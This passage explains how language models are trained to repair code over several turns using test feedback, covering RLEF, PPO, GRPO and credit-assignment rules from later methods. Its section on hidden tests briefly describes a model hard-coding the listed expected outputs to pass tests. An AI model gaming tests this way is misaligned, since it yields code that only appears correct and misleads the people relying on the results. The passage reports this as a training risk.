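# Turn-by-turn test feedback in training language models to repair code

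## What happens when a model is trained to repair code over several turns?

Turn-by-turn test feedback is a method of training language models to program. The model writes a complete program, a computer runs it against a set of tests, and the results go back to the model as text so that it can write another version. The training uses reinforcement learning, which gives the model's outputs a numerical score (the reward) and adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Programming suits this kind of training because a computer can score a program without a human judge. In the best-known version, *RLEF* (short for reinforcement learning from execution feedback), Gehring, Zheng and colleagues at Meta (2024) trained Llama models on problems from programming competitions. *MusaCoder* (2026) has since applied the method to kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics processors.

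### One episode, from problem to verdict

An episode starts with a problem in ordinary language, usually with a sample input and its correct output. The model writes a program, and the training system runs it on the public tests, whose results the model may see. If any test fails, the system writes a message called execution feedback. In the template that Gehring and colleagues used, the message lists each failed input and the reason for the failure. If the program printed the wrong output, the message shows both the expected and actual outputs. If it crashed, the message contains the stack trace (the record of where it crashed). If it took too long or ran out of memory, the message contains a line stating that. The message ends with a request to try again.

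The model then writes a second complete program, with the problem, its first program and the feedback all in its context. *Beyond Binary* (2026) writes the situation at turn $t$ as

$$s_t = (x, y_1, o_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, o_{t-1}),$$

where $x$ is the problem, each $y$ is a program and each $o$ is the feedback on it. Nothing drops out of this history, so a third program can draw on both earlier failures.

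The episode ends when a program passes every public test or when the model reaches the turn limit, which Gehring and colleagues set at three. The last program is the final answer. The system also runs it on the hidden tests, and the outcome determines whether the model solved the problem.

One of their recorded episodes shows the whole cycle. The problem gives two integers, $l$ and $r$, and asks for the largest remainder from dividing one number in that range by another that is no larger. The model's first program mostly printed half of $r$. It got three of the four cases in the public test right, but for the range 8 to 26 it printed 13 when the answer is 12. Given its output and the expected one, the model wrote a second program that tried every divisor in the range. This would have taken about two minutes on a case running up to 999,999,999, and the only feedback was that execution took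 too long. The third program worked out the best divisor directly, did a single division, and passed the public and hidden tests.

### Two routes for a test result

Test results reach the model in two ways that are easy to confuse. The first is as text during the episode. This text changes what the model writes next but not its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). After training, a user who has tests to run can still supply this text.

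Test results also affect the model through reward, a number that the training algorithm uses to update the weights after the episode. The model never reads this number, and it is not used after training. RLEF shows the model test results as text at every turn but gives its main reward only once, at the end. Another method might show the same text and reward each attempt separately. So the phrase "feedback at every turn" does not specify when or how often the model receives a reward.

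### Why some tests stay hidden

The feedback message contains expected outputs, so a model could write a program that checks for the listed input and prints the listed answer. If the same tests also set the reward, training would reinforce this trick. Gehring and colleagues keep some tests hidden mainly for this reason, but also because running a short public suite at every turn is faster than running the full one. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022) had already warned in *CodeRL* that MBPP, a collection of short Python exercises whose tests all appear in the prompt, might occasionally lead models to hard-code answers.

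Public tests are also few. The validation and test problems in CodeContests, the competition dataset used in RLEF, have between one and seven each, with a median of one. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), which introduced the dataset, reports that false positive rates of 30–60% were normal in earlier datasets, where a false positive is a wrong program that passes the tests. Extra generated tests lowered the rate to 4% in CodeContests. Passing so few public tests is weak evidence that a program is correct, but it ends the episode, so a wrong program that passes them gets no error message and no further turn.

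Not everyone draws this line. The formal set-up in *Beyond Binary* has a single suite, which both supplies the feedback and ends the episode.

Now take an invented episode of three turns. The first program passes 40% of the hidden tests, the second 20% and the third 100%. Both of the early programs fail the public tests, so the episode goes on; the third passes them and it stops. Going by scores alone, the second attempt was a step backwards. But where the first program had merely printed a wrong number, the second crashed, and its stack trace points to the faulty line that both programs share. The third program is correct because of that message. (The model never learns of the 40% or the 20%, since those come from hidden tests.)

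The second attempt was the worst program of the three but probably the most useful, so it is unclear whether training should make it more or less likely. *MURPHY* (2025), a later training method, is based on the observation that a failed program can expose the case or runtime error that makes a later fix possible. Deciding how much each attempt contributed, and so how strongly to reinforce it, is the problem of credit assignment.

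### How reward becomes a change in the model

In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning the model is a *policy*: given all the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible continuation. The *return* from turn $t$ is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end of the episode,

$$G_t = \sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t} r_i ,$$

where $r_i$ is the reward at turn $i$, $T$ is the last turn, and the discount $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. RLEF sets it to 1, which means no shrinking.

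If the invented episode earns a single reward of 1 for its correct final program, the return with no discount is 1 from every turn. If each attempt instead earns a reward equal to the share of hidden tests it passes, the returns are 1.6, 1.2 and 1.0. The first attempt has the highest return largely because its return includes the rewards of the later attempts. A raw return is therefore a poor measure of an attempt and needs to be compared with a baseline.

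A *value function* supplies that comparison. It is a learned prediction of the return from a given point, and subtracting it from the actual return gives the *advantage*, $A_t = G_t - V(s_t)$. If the prediction before an attempt was 0.3 and the actual return was 1, the advantage is 0.7, and training makes the attempt more likely. A negative advantage makes it less likely.

Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, trains a value function alongside the policy. It collects a batch of episodes, computes the advantages, and then makes several passes of updates over the same batch. The danger in reusing data like this is an update so large that it wrecks the policy. PPO therefore tracks the ratio $\rho_t$ between the new and the old probability of what the policy did, and maximizes

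$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\big].$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, once a good action has become 20% more probable than it was, making it even more probable does not increase the objective. Schulman and colleagues compared versions on seven simulated robotics tasks, using a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82. The average without clipping or any other restraint was −0.39, pulled below zero by one task on which training went very badly.

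For language models the value function is expensive. As *DeepSeekMath* (2024) points out, it is typically another model about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train well when the reward arrives only at the last token (tokens being the word fragments a language model writes one at a time). The alternative in that work, group relative policy optimization or GRPO, does away with it. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of $G$ outputs, scores all of them, and uses the group's own average as the baseline:

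$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

Every token of output $i$ receives the same $\hat{A}_i$, and PPO's clipping still applies. *DeepSeekMath* used a large group of 64 outputs per question.

Suppose the model samples four programs for one problem, and one solves it (reward 1) while the others get a reward of 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the advantage is roughly +1.73 for the correct program and −0.58 for each of the others. If the best program instead passes only 40% of the tests and gets a reward of 0.4, its advantage is still about +1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale. GRPO therefore favors programs that score better than the other samples, however low their absolute scores. If all four programs score the same, the model learns nothing from the group.

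The formula assumes that everything in the group answers the same prompt. The three attempts in the invented episode have different prompts, since the second attempt's prompt includes the first program and its error message. The simplest way round this, which *MURPHY* uses as a baseline under the name GRPO-MT, is to compare whole episodes on the same problem and give every token the model wrote in an episode the same advantage, based on the episode's final reward. The feedback text is left out of the update, so the model isn't trained to write error messages. All three attempts in the example therefore get equal credit, including the one that passed 20%. PPO can give attempts different advantages even when the only reward comes at the end, because its value function makes a new prediction at each turn.

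### From prompting to training

Models were prompted to repair code over several turns before they were trained to do it. In *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023) used a few worked examples in the prompt to get a model to run its code, explain it and revise it, without changing its weights. On MBPP they showed the model one of each problem's three tests and held back the other two. Accuracy rose by up to 12% on the tasks that came with tests. *Reflexion* (2023) had the model write its own tests and a short reflection between attempts. GPT-4's score on HumanEval, a standard set of Python functions to complete, rose from 80% to 91%, but on MBPP the method did worse than its baseline. If the model writes poor tests, they will also guide its revisions poorly.

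In 2022, Le and colleagues had trained separate models to generate and repair code. The generator was trained with a reward that ranged from −1.0 for code that did not compile to +1.0 for code that passed every test, but it never received test results as input. The repair model received the problem, the failed program, and a summary of the test results that gave the type of outcome and a subtype such as "syntax error". It was trained without reward, by imitation, on pairs of a failed program and a known correct one. At test time, the system allowed at most one round of repair. Gehring and colleagues later built a similar repair model on top of an 8-billion-parameter Llama. The pair solved 12.6% of the CodeContests test set with up to three programs per problem, compared with 16.0% for a single model of the same size trained with RLEF.

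Training looked necessary because repair had little advantage over writing new programs when both used the same number of samples. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison, counting each repair as another program. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each failure once, it solved 1.05 times as many problems as it did with twenty independent programs. With two initial programs and ten repairs of each, the ratio fell to 0.97. Gains were larger on hard problems. Diagnosis seemed to be the bottleneck, since the share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% to 52.6% when human programmers, rather than GPT-4, explained the failures.

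This is in tension with the claim of Chen and colleagues that self-debugging can match baselines that use more than ten times as many candidate programs. Different baselines probably explain part of the discrepancy. Chen and colleagues' baselines chose one program by majority vote over the candidates' outputs, while Olausson and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any sample passed the full tests, which makes extra independent samples much more useful.

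Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, made the same criticism of three elaborate debugging and reflection systems tested on HumanEval. Calling GPT-4 up to five times, with slightly more randomness each time, was about as accurate as the best of them. *Reflexion* cost over 50% more than this simple baseline, and one of the other systems cost over 50 times as much. HumanEval is easy, and Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that debugging may help on harder tasks.

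On harder problems, though, feedback did not help untrained models much. Gehring and colleagues found that, with three programs per CodeContests problem, GPT-4o solved 25.3% of problems when it wrote the programs independently and 24.3% when it wrote them over three turns with feedback. The 70-billion-parameter Llama gained about one percentage point from feedback, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama lost about one. Before training, the Llama models often responded to an error message by returning the same program.

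## How does RLEF train a model, and when does it pay the reward?

Gehring and colleagues attribute the poor results of untrained models to a lack of *grounding*, by which they mean the ability to use automatic feedback, such as a test result, in the next step. RLEF trains this ability directly by running the model through the three-turn episode repeatedly on practice problems and rewarding it for ending with a correct program. The work first appeared in October 2024, and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) published it in 2025.

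The practice problems come from the training set of CodeContests, which has 13,328 problems. Gehring and colleagues discarded 669 of them because they lacked either public or hidden tests. They kept 117 validation problems out of training to choose settings and pick the best saved copy of each model, and 165 test problems for the final scores. All programs were in Python.

The RLEF paper reports results for three of Meta's Llama models: Llama 3.0 with 8 billion parameters (8B), Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. All three were "Instruct" versions, which Meta had already tuned to follow instructions. They could already write code in the requested format, so they didn't need to be trained to imitate examples before reinforcement learning.

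### A reward for the final program

In the notation of the previous section, where $s_t$ is everything in the model's context at turn $t$ and $y_t$ is its response, RLEF's reward at turn $t$ is

$$R_t = r_t - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_0(y_t \mid s_t)},$$

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the episode ends and all tests pass,} \\ -1 & \text{if the episode ends and any test fails,} \\ -0.2 & \text{if } y_t \text{ contains no valid code,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

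"All tests" means the public and hidden tests together. The score is all or nothing, so a final program that fails one hidden test out of a hundred gets −1, the same as one that fails all of them.

The −0.2 penalty discourages responses with no valid code, which models in early experiments sometimes wrote before the final turn. If the only reward came at the end, such a response would not lower it as long as a later program was correct. A final response without valid code needs no separate penalty because it already gets −1 for failing the tests.

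The other term in $R_t$ is the KL penalty, named for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the original Llama model. The penalty lowers the reward for responses that are more probable under $\pi$ than under $\pi_0$. This keeps the model close to its starting point and makes it less likely to put all its probability on a few outputs. The constant $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty, is 0.05.

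Gehring and colleagues had to adjust this penalty for length. The probability of a response is normally the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If the model in training gives each token of a 300-token program twice the probability that the original model gave it, the logarithm of the ratio is 300 × log 2, or about 208, and the penalty is about 10, far larger than any reward for solving the problem. The model could easily reduce this penalty by writing less, especially in the early turns, where the only other penalty is the 0.2 for leaving out the code. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean of the token probabilities instead of the product, which averages the logarithm over the tokens. The penalty in the example then falls to about 0.035 for a program of any length.

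RLEF rewards only the final program for its test results, although the model reads test results at every turn and the formula defines a reward at every turn. The −0.2 penalty and the KL penalty apply at every turn, but the first depends on whether the response contains code and the second on how probable the response is. If the episode continues after the first program, that program gets 0 whether it passes nine of ten public tests or none, as long as it contains valid code.

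RLEF doesn't discount later rewards, so a correct program on the third turn receives the same reward as one on the first. Solving a problem early helps only because the model can't then run out of turns. A wrong program that passes the public tests ends the episode immediately, with a reward of −1.

### A value for every turn

The value function works turn by turn. It is a second language model that starts from the same Llama weights but has a new output layer that produces a single number. At the end of each prompt, before the model writes its next program, the value function predicts the return from that point. Subtracting that prediction from the actual return gives the turn's advantage, which every token in the response shares. A faulty line therefore gets the same advantage as the correct lines around it, but programs at different turns of an episode can get different advantages. PPO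 still computes and clips the probability ratio separately for each token.

In early experiments, Gehring and colleagues found that combining a token-level policy with a turn-level value function worked better than using tokens for both or turns for both. A token-level value function may work less well because a prediction made halfway through a program has little new information to draw on until the program is run.

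The invented episode from the previous section shows what these advantages do. Its second program crashes but exposes the fault, and its third is correct. If the KL term is left out and the crashing program counts as valid code, the rewards for the three turns are 0, 0 and 1, and the return from every turn is 1. The shares of hidden tests that the first two programs passed don't affect these values.

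Suppose the value function predicts returns of −0.5, −0.6 and 0.2 before the first, second and third turns. With a reward of +1 for success and −1 for failure, a predicted return of $v$ means a $(1+v)/2$ chance of success, so these predictions correspond to chances of 25%, 20% and 60%.

| Turn | Reward | Return | Predicted return | RLEF's advantage | One-step estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | −0.1 |
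| 2 | 0 | 1 | −0.6 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The last column uses the same predictions in another way, which RLEF does not adopt. A one-step estimate takes the reward at a turn, adds the prediction for the next turn and subtracts the prediction for the current one:

$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where the value after the last turn is zero. It measures how much the outlook changed over that one turn. The first failure lowered the chance of success from 25% to 20%, so its estimate is slightly negative. The second failure raised the chance from 20% to 60% and gets 0.8, as much as the correct program. So the one-step estimate picks out the failure that gave the model useful information.

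RLEF's advantages don't show which attempts made progress. The first attempt brought the model no closer to a solution, yet it gets 1.5, nearly as much as the second. Each turn's advantage is the sum of the one-step estimates from that turn to the end. For the first turn that is −0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8, which includes the progress that the second and third attempts made. The third attempt, which is the correct program, gets the smallest advantage because success was already likely by then.

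RLEF's value function (its "critic") therefore supplies a baseline. Each turn's advantage is how much better or worse the episode turned out than the value function predicted at that point, but this doesn't divide the result among the turns. If the third program had failed, the return from every turn would have been −1, and the advantages would have been −0.5, −0.4 and −1.2. RLEF would then have made the informative second attempt less likely. The one-step estimate for that attempt would still have been 0.8, because it doesn't depend on the third program's result.

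If the 60% is accurate, RLEF gives the right credit on average. Six in ten episodes that reach the third turn in this way then succeed, so the average advantage of the second attempt is 0.6 × 1.6 + 0.4 × (−0.4) = 0.8, the same as the one-step estimate. RLEF's estimate from any single episode is noisy, but it depends less on the quality of the critic than a one-step estimate does. The one-step estimate relies on the critic's prediction for the next turn, which is very unreliable early in training, when the critic's output layer is still close to random.

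### The training run

In each round of training, the model writes 1,024 episodes, which are split across four updates of 256. Each episode therefore contributes to only one update, although PPO permits several passes over the same batch. The 8B models went through 12,000 updates, or about 3 million episodes, an average of about 240 attempts at each training problem. The 70B model went through 8,000 updates, or about 2 million episodes, an average of about 160 attempts at each problem.

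Generating the programs takes more hardware than training on them. The 8B run used 288 Nvidia H100 GPUs, 160 to generate programs and 128 to update the weights. The 70B run used 2,304, split into 1,280 and 1,024. Each run took about 20 hours, or roughly 5,800 GPU-hours for the 8B model and 46,000 for the 70B model. Some of that compute went to training the critic.

The two groups of GPUs run without waiting for each other, so the programs come from a slightly outdated copy of the model. To correct for this, Gehring and colleagues gave less weight to tokens that the newer model was less likely to write than the outdated copy.

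### Solve rates before and after training

RLEF raised the share of CodeContests test problems solved by Llama 3.1 8B from 10.5% to 16.0%, and by the 70B model from 27.5% to 40.1%, with one episode of at most three programs per problem. The older Llama 3.0 8B had the largest proportional gain, from 3.2% to 12.1%, and Gehring and colleagues suggest that RLEF might partly replace instruction tuning where a computer can check the answers. The test set is small enough that each problem accounts for 0.6 of a percentage point, so the 70B model's gain is about 21 more problems.

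The gains were smaller when the models had more tries. Gehring and colleagues gave each model a budget of 100 programs per problem, spread over 33 episodes, and counted a problem as solved if any of ten selected programs was correct. RLEF raised the 70B model's solve rate on the test set from 50.3% to 54.5%, and the 8B model's from 24.8% to 28.7%. They took the smaller gains as a sign that reinforcement learning had made the programs less varied, since variety matters more when many samples are available.

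Some of the improvement carried over to easier problems with a different feedback format. HumanEval+ and MBPP+ add many tests to the Python benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP. The models received feedback from the original tests and were scored on the extra ones. The 70B model rose from 75.0% to 80.4% on HumanEval+ and from 70.2% to 72.2% on MBPP+. The 8B model rose from 63.9% to 69.5% on HumanEval+ and from 60.5% to 63.1% on MBPP+.

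The best earlier result on the CodeContests test set was 29%, from AlphaCodium, a hand-built system that took GPT-4 through planning, test writing and repair, and selected five programs out of 100 for each problem. The RLEF-trained 70B model beat that score with a single answer after writing at most three programs. On the validation set, though, AlphaCodium's 44% was higher than the 37.5% that the trained model reached with three programs. Some of the performance also comes from Llama itself. Without RLEF training, the 70B model came within two points of AlphaCodium's test score with three programs. With 100 programs, it beat all the earlier results in the comparison, though it had ten selected programs to AlphaCodium's five.

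The 40.1% figure is in some doubt, because Gehring and colleagues report it in their tables but give 38.0% in the text where they compare the model with AlphaCodium. Both figures remain in the February 2025 revision. The 38.0% also appears in an appendix, next to a validation score of 34.0% where the tables have 37.5%. The lower pair probably comes from another saved copy of the model or an earlier evaluation. The discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with AlphaCodium, but it does mean that two-point gaps between 70B results deserve little weight.

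In an experiment described in the appendix, the trained models received more feedback while they worked on a problem, seeing up to eight failures from the full set of tests, including hidden ones. The 70B model improved from 38.0% to 40.9% on the test problems. The 8B model dropped from 16.0% to 14.4%, although it gained about a point on the validation problems. Adding more test results to the message therefore doesn't always help, at least for a model trained on short messages.

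All these scores come from 2024 models. Gehring and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results in their first abstract, but wrote of "large performance gains" in the ICML version. In a summary for lay readers, they claimed top performance only relative to the models' size and acknowledged that separate work on reasoning had also brought significant gains in coding. The differences between training methods, all measured on the same Llama models, are more informative today than the absolute scores.

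### Is the gain due to RLEF's way of training?

Gehring and colleagues also tried giving the Llama 3.1 Instruct models a few examples, training them to imitate successful episodes, and training them with ordinary reinforcement learning on a single attempt. Any of these might have worked as well as reinforcement learning over several turns, so a higher score after training doesn't by itself show that the multi-turn method was necessary. The table gives the percentage of problems solved in one episode of up to three turns, with the validation set first and the test set second.

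| Method | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 8.9 / 10.5 | 25.9 / 27.5 |
| Examples in the prompt | 8.5 / 8.5 | 22.5 / 20.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.3 / 10.0 | 27.7 / 27.2 |
| Single-turn reinforcement learning | 10.2 / 10.9 | 31.1 / 32.9 |
| RLEF | 17.2 / 16.0 | 37.5 / 40.1 |

Putting examples in the prompt lowered performance, and the 70B model lost seven points on the test set. The examples were complete episodes in which an earlier program had failed and a later one succeeded.

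For supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given texts, Gehring and colleagues ran the 70B model, before any RLEF training, through 100 episodes on each training problem. They kept the 313,639 episodes that ended in a correct program, roughly a quarter of the total. They then trained the models to reproduce the last program of each episode, given everything before it, which worked slightly better than training on all the programs. The models improved slightly on the validation set but not on the test set.

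Supervised fine-tuning and RLEF both use episodes on the same problems and rely on the tests to identify a correct final program. But fine-tuning used a fixed set of successes, while RLEF kept generating new episodes with the current model and also learned from failures, through the −1 reward. The experiment doesn't separate these two differences, so either could explain why RLEF did so much better. Fine-tuning did help Llama models without instruction tuning, which had scored very low with examples in the prompt. The 70B version rose from 5.8% to 10.9% on the test set, but it remained far below the Instruct model that had no further training.

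Single-turn reinforcement learning is the most informative comparison because it differs least from RLEF. The model trains in the same loop on the same problems but gets only one attempt at each, so it never sees execution feedback during training. Gehring and colleagues dropped the −0.2 penalty because the only response is also the final one, and a final response without valid code already gets −1. They then gave the trained model three turns with feedback, as they did for all the other methods.

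Single-turn training brought the 70B model to 32.9% on the test set, 5.4 points above the untrained model. RLEF scored another 7.2 points higher, so a little under half of the 70B model's gain required no practice at responding to test results. Some of that share presumably comes from getting better at competition problems, and Gehring and colleagues attribute the benefit over several turns to a weak ability to use feedback that the 70B model had from the start. The 8B model had no such ability to build on. Single-turn training raised its score from 10.5% to 10.9%, a difference of less than one test problem, and practically its whole gain came from training over several turns.

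Training over several turns can raise the score in two ways. The model may learn to act on the error messages, or it may learn to make its second and third programs differ more from the first, which would help even if it ignored the messages. The solve rates don't show which of these happened, so Gehring and colleagues ran a separate experiment in which they replaced the real feedback with feedback from unrelated problems.

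## How can later results be credited to earlier attempts?

RLEF's value function gives each attempt its own baseline, but every attempt in an episode still shares the same final reward. Several later methods calculate credit from the test scores instead, and most of them don't need a value function. They differ in how much of a later success they credit to the failed attempts before it.

The invented episode, in which the three attempts scored 40%, 20% and 100%, is a useful check on these rules. The second program's crash made the third program possible, so a good rule should give the second attempt at least as much credit as the first.

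### Copying the final score to every attempt

Under GRPO-MT, the baseline in *MURPHY*, the credits in the invented episode are 1, 1 and 1. A useful failure gets no more credit than a useless one, but a difference can emerge over many episodes. If one kind of failure leads to a correct repair 60% of the time and another kind 20% of the time, the first will appear in more successful episodes, so training will reinforce it more strongly on average. Individual comparisons are noisy, though. If the model writes one repair for each failure, the better failure gets more credit in only 48% of comparisons, the two tie in 44%, and the worse failure gets more in 8%.

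The model also rarely writes the same failing program twice, so it has to learn from loosely similar cases. Other rules are meant to reduce the noise by using the scores of intermediate programs or sampling more repairs. Some also change which behavior earns the most reward, and more data won't correct that.

### Adding later scores at a discount

Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform for graphics processors. A kernel must be correct and should also be fast. An incorrect kernel scores 0. A correct one scores 0.3 plus its speedup, which is the running time of a standard PyTorch implementation divided by the kernel's. A correct kernel that takes twice as long as PyTorch therefore scores 0.8.

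The researchers first considered two simple rules. One gave each kernel only its own score, so a poor kernel got no credit for leading to a good one. The other gave every kernel the best score in the episode, regardless of what it had contributed. They settled on a compromise, the discounted return from the first section with $\gamma = 0.4$. Each kernel gets its own score plus 40% of the next one's, 16% of the one after that, and so on.

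In the invented episode, the third attempt gets 1.0. The second gets 0.2 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.6, and the first gets 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.16 × 1.0 = 0.64. Most of the credit for the second attempt, which crashed, now comes from the correct program that followed it. The first attempt still gets slightly more credit than the second because its own score was higher.

The rule has more effect on kernels, where a wrong answer scores 0 by itself. If a wrong kernel leads to a correct one that runs at half PyTorch's speed, and then to one that runs at 1.5 times PyTorch's speed, the scores are 0, 0.8 and 1.8. The credits are about 0.61, 1.52 and 1.8, so the wrong kernel gets about a third as much credit as the best one.

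Baronio and colleagues also tried replacing the sum with a maximum, so that each kernel gets the best discounted score from that turn onward. They tested both forms at discounts of 0.4 and 0.8. Applied to the invented episode, the four versions give these credits:

| Rule | First attempt | Second attempt | Third attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, discount 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Sum, discount 0.8 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
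| Maximum, discount 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Maximum, discount 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Only the maximum with a discount of 0.8 gives the informative crash more credit than the first attempt. The sum with the same discount gives the first attempt the most credit, because that attempt's total includes discounted rewards from all later attempts.

Training with the sum and a discount of 0.4 produced kernels that were slower and less often correct on the first turn but improved the most over eight turns. The maximum with a discount of 0.8 did better when the model had fewer turns. This ranking is tentative because Baronio and colleagues were limited to 80 gradient steps and a small set of comparisons. It also may not carry over to tasks where an episode stops at the first correct program.

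Another weakness is that their baseline favors early kernels over late ones. For each problem the model writes 16 episodes of four turns, and the algorithm treats the 64 kernels as separate training examples and normalizes their credits together. But an early kernel's credit includes more later scores than a late one's. If all 64 kernels score 1, the credits in each episode at a discount of 0.4 are 1.62, 1.56, 1.4 and 1. The last kernel falls below the average and gets a negative advantage, although it is as good as the rest. At a discount of 0.8, the first kernel would get almost three times as much credit as the last. Baronio and colleagues suggest that a learned value function might give a better baseline.

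### Rewarding the change in score

Another rule sets each attempt's reward to the change it makes in the score. In the invented episode, the first program raises the score from 0 to 0.4, the second lowers it to 0.2, and the third raises it to 1.0. The rewards are 0.4, −0.2 and 0.8, which add up to the final score of 1.0.

They always add up this way, because every intermediate score enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied extra rewards with this property. Such rewards, known as *shaping*, guide a learner towards a goal, but they can also teach it to collect the extra rewards and neglect the goal. Ng and colleagues showed that this can't happen if the extra reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ has the form

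$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where the potential $\Phi$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. Adding $F$ leaves the best policies unchanged. The condition is also necessary, as Ng and colleagues proved: any other addition may make a worse policy optimal unless one assumes more about the task. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that don't fit the formula.

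Rewarding the change in score is a form of potential-based shaping. Suppose the original reward comes only at the end and equals the share of tests the last program passes. Let the potential be the latest program's score, with a value of zero before the first program and after the episode ends, and set the discount to 1. If three successive programs score 0.4, 0.2 and 1.0, shaping adds 0.4 − 0 = 0.4 on the first turn and 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 on the second. The episode ends on the third turn, so the potential drops from 0.2 to 0 and the reward is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Each turn's reward equals the change in score, so a policy that is best for the final score is also best for the changes in score. Kevin's discounted sum has no such guarantee, because it rewards intermediate scores and never subtracts those rewards later.

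But rewarding each attempt for its change in score doesn't alter the advantage if returns are undiscounted and the value function is accurate. The return from the second turn onward is −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, which is the final score minus the 0.4 that the first program reached. Later attempts can't change that 0.4, and an accurate value function would subtract it, so the advantage is the same as with one reward at the end. The rule matters only with a less accurate baseline, or when each attempt gets credit for its own change and little or none for later changes.

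In the second case the useful crash gets −0.2, and training makes it less likely. The one-step estimate in the RLEF example has the same form but uses the value function's prediction as the potential. It gave the same attempt 0.8 because that prediction rose after the crash. A test score is a poor potential when a program can fail more tests and still reveal more about the fault.

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2024) introduces SCoRe, a method that uses the change in score to solve a different problem. Kumar and colleagues found that models trained by imitation often learned to make no edits, which they called behavior collapse. Models might learn this because repeating a correct answer keeps it correct, while changing an answer without knowing whether it is wrong risks spoiling it. In SCoRe, the model answers a question, receives a fixed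 message saying there may be an error, and answers again. The message contains no test results, so SCoRe doesn't use execution feedback.

SCoRe first runs a phase of reinforcement learning to obtain a starting model that is less prone to collapse. It then rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress to the second. *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which reimplemented the method as a baseline, gives the second attempt's reward as

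$$r_2 + \alpha\,(r_2 - r_1), \qquad \alpha = 10.$$

If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0, correcting an error earns 11, repeating a correct answer earns 1, repeating a wrong answer earns 0, and changing a correct answer to a wrong one earns -10. A model that never changes its answer therefore never gets the bonus.

The bonus contains a difference in scores, but it is not potential-based shaping. The terms would cancel only if the first attempt had its own bonus of $\alpha r_1$. Without it, a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 11 over the episode, while two correct answers earn 2, so the bonus can favor a poor first attempt. Kumar and colleagues evidently thought preventing collapse was more important than guaranteeing that the bonus wouldn't change the optimal policy. They report that SCoRe improved the self-correction of two Gemini models by 15.6% on MATH, a set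 of mathematics problems, and by 9.1% on HumanEval. They trained with only one round of correction per episode, so these results don't show how a progress bonus works over longer episodes.

### Crediting tests that the model writes itself

*ReVeal* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) rewards changes in score over up to three training turns. It doesn't need public tests, because the model writes its own test cases after each program, and a Python interpreter runs them and returns the results. During training, the system first checks these tests against a known correct solution and runs only the valid ones on the model's program. After training, no such solution is available, so the model depends on the quality of its own tests.

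The training algorithm, turn-aware policy optimization (TAPO), combines three rewards. The first depends on the final program and applies to everything the model wrote in the episode. It is five times the share of tests the final program passes, plus 1 if the formatting is correct or minus 1 if it is not. The second applies to each program. The first program receives its pass rate, and each later program receives the change in pass rate from the previous one. The third applies to each set of tests the model writes and equals the share of those tests that the known correct solution passes.

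TAPO passes some of this credit backwards, but only to the tests. Each set of tests gets its own reward plus the change in score of the next program:

$$R^{\text{tests}}_t = r^{\text{tests}}_t + (p_{t+1} - p_t),$$

where $p_t$ is the pass rate of the program at turn $t$. A program gets only its own change.

Suppose that in the invented episode all the formatting is correct and all the model's own tests are valid. Everything in the episode gets 6 from the final reward. Adding the changes in score gives the three programs 6.4, 5.8 and 6.8. The tests written after the first program get 6 + 1 − 0.2 = 6.8, and those written after the second get 6 + 1 + 0.8 = 7.8. TAPO therefore credits the tests that exposed the fault, while the crashing program gets the least. A value function then supplies the baseline, as in RLEF.

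Jin and colleagues chose this asymmetry because the model could write trivial code that is easy to test if a program shared in the reward for the tests after it. However, the asymmetry also means that a program gets no turn-level credit for failing in an informative way. The shaping theorem no longer applies either, because it concerns the total reward over an episode, whereas TAPO counts only one change in score. A program that lowers the score is therefore treated as a decline even if it leads directly to a much better one, and only the shared final reward can reflect that later improvement.

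### Sampling several repairs of each failure

Under the rules described so far, the credit a failed attempt receives depends on a single continuation, which may have been lucky or unlucky. *MURPHY* samples several continuations. The model first writes eight programs for each training problem. Those that pass all the tests need no repair. Each of the others goes into a new prompt with the problem and the execution feedback, and the model writes eight repairs. If all eight first attempts fail, this produces a tree of 72 programs. Most of the experiments use these two turns, though the procedure extends to more.

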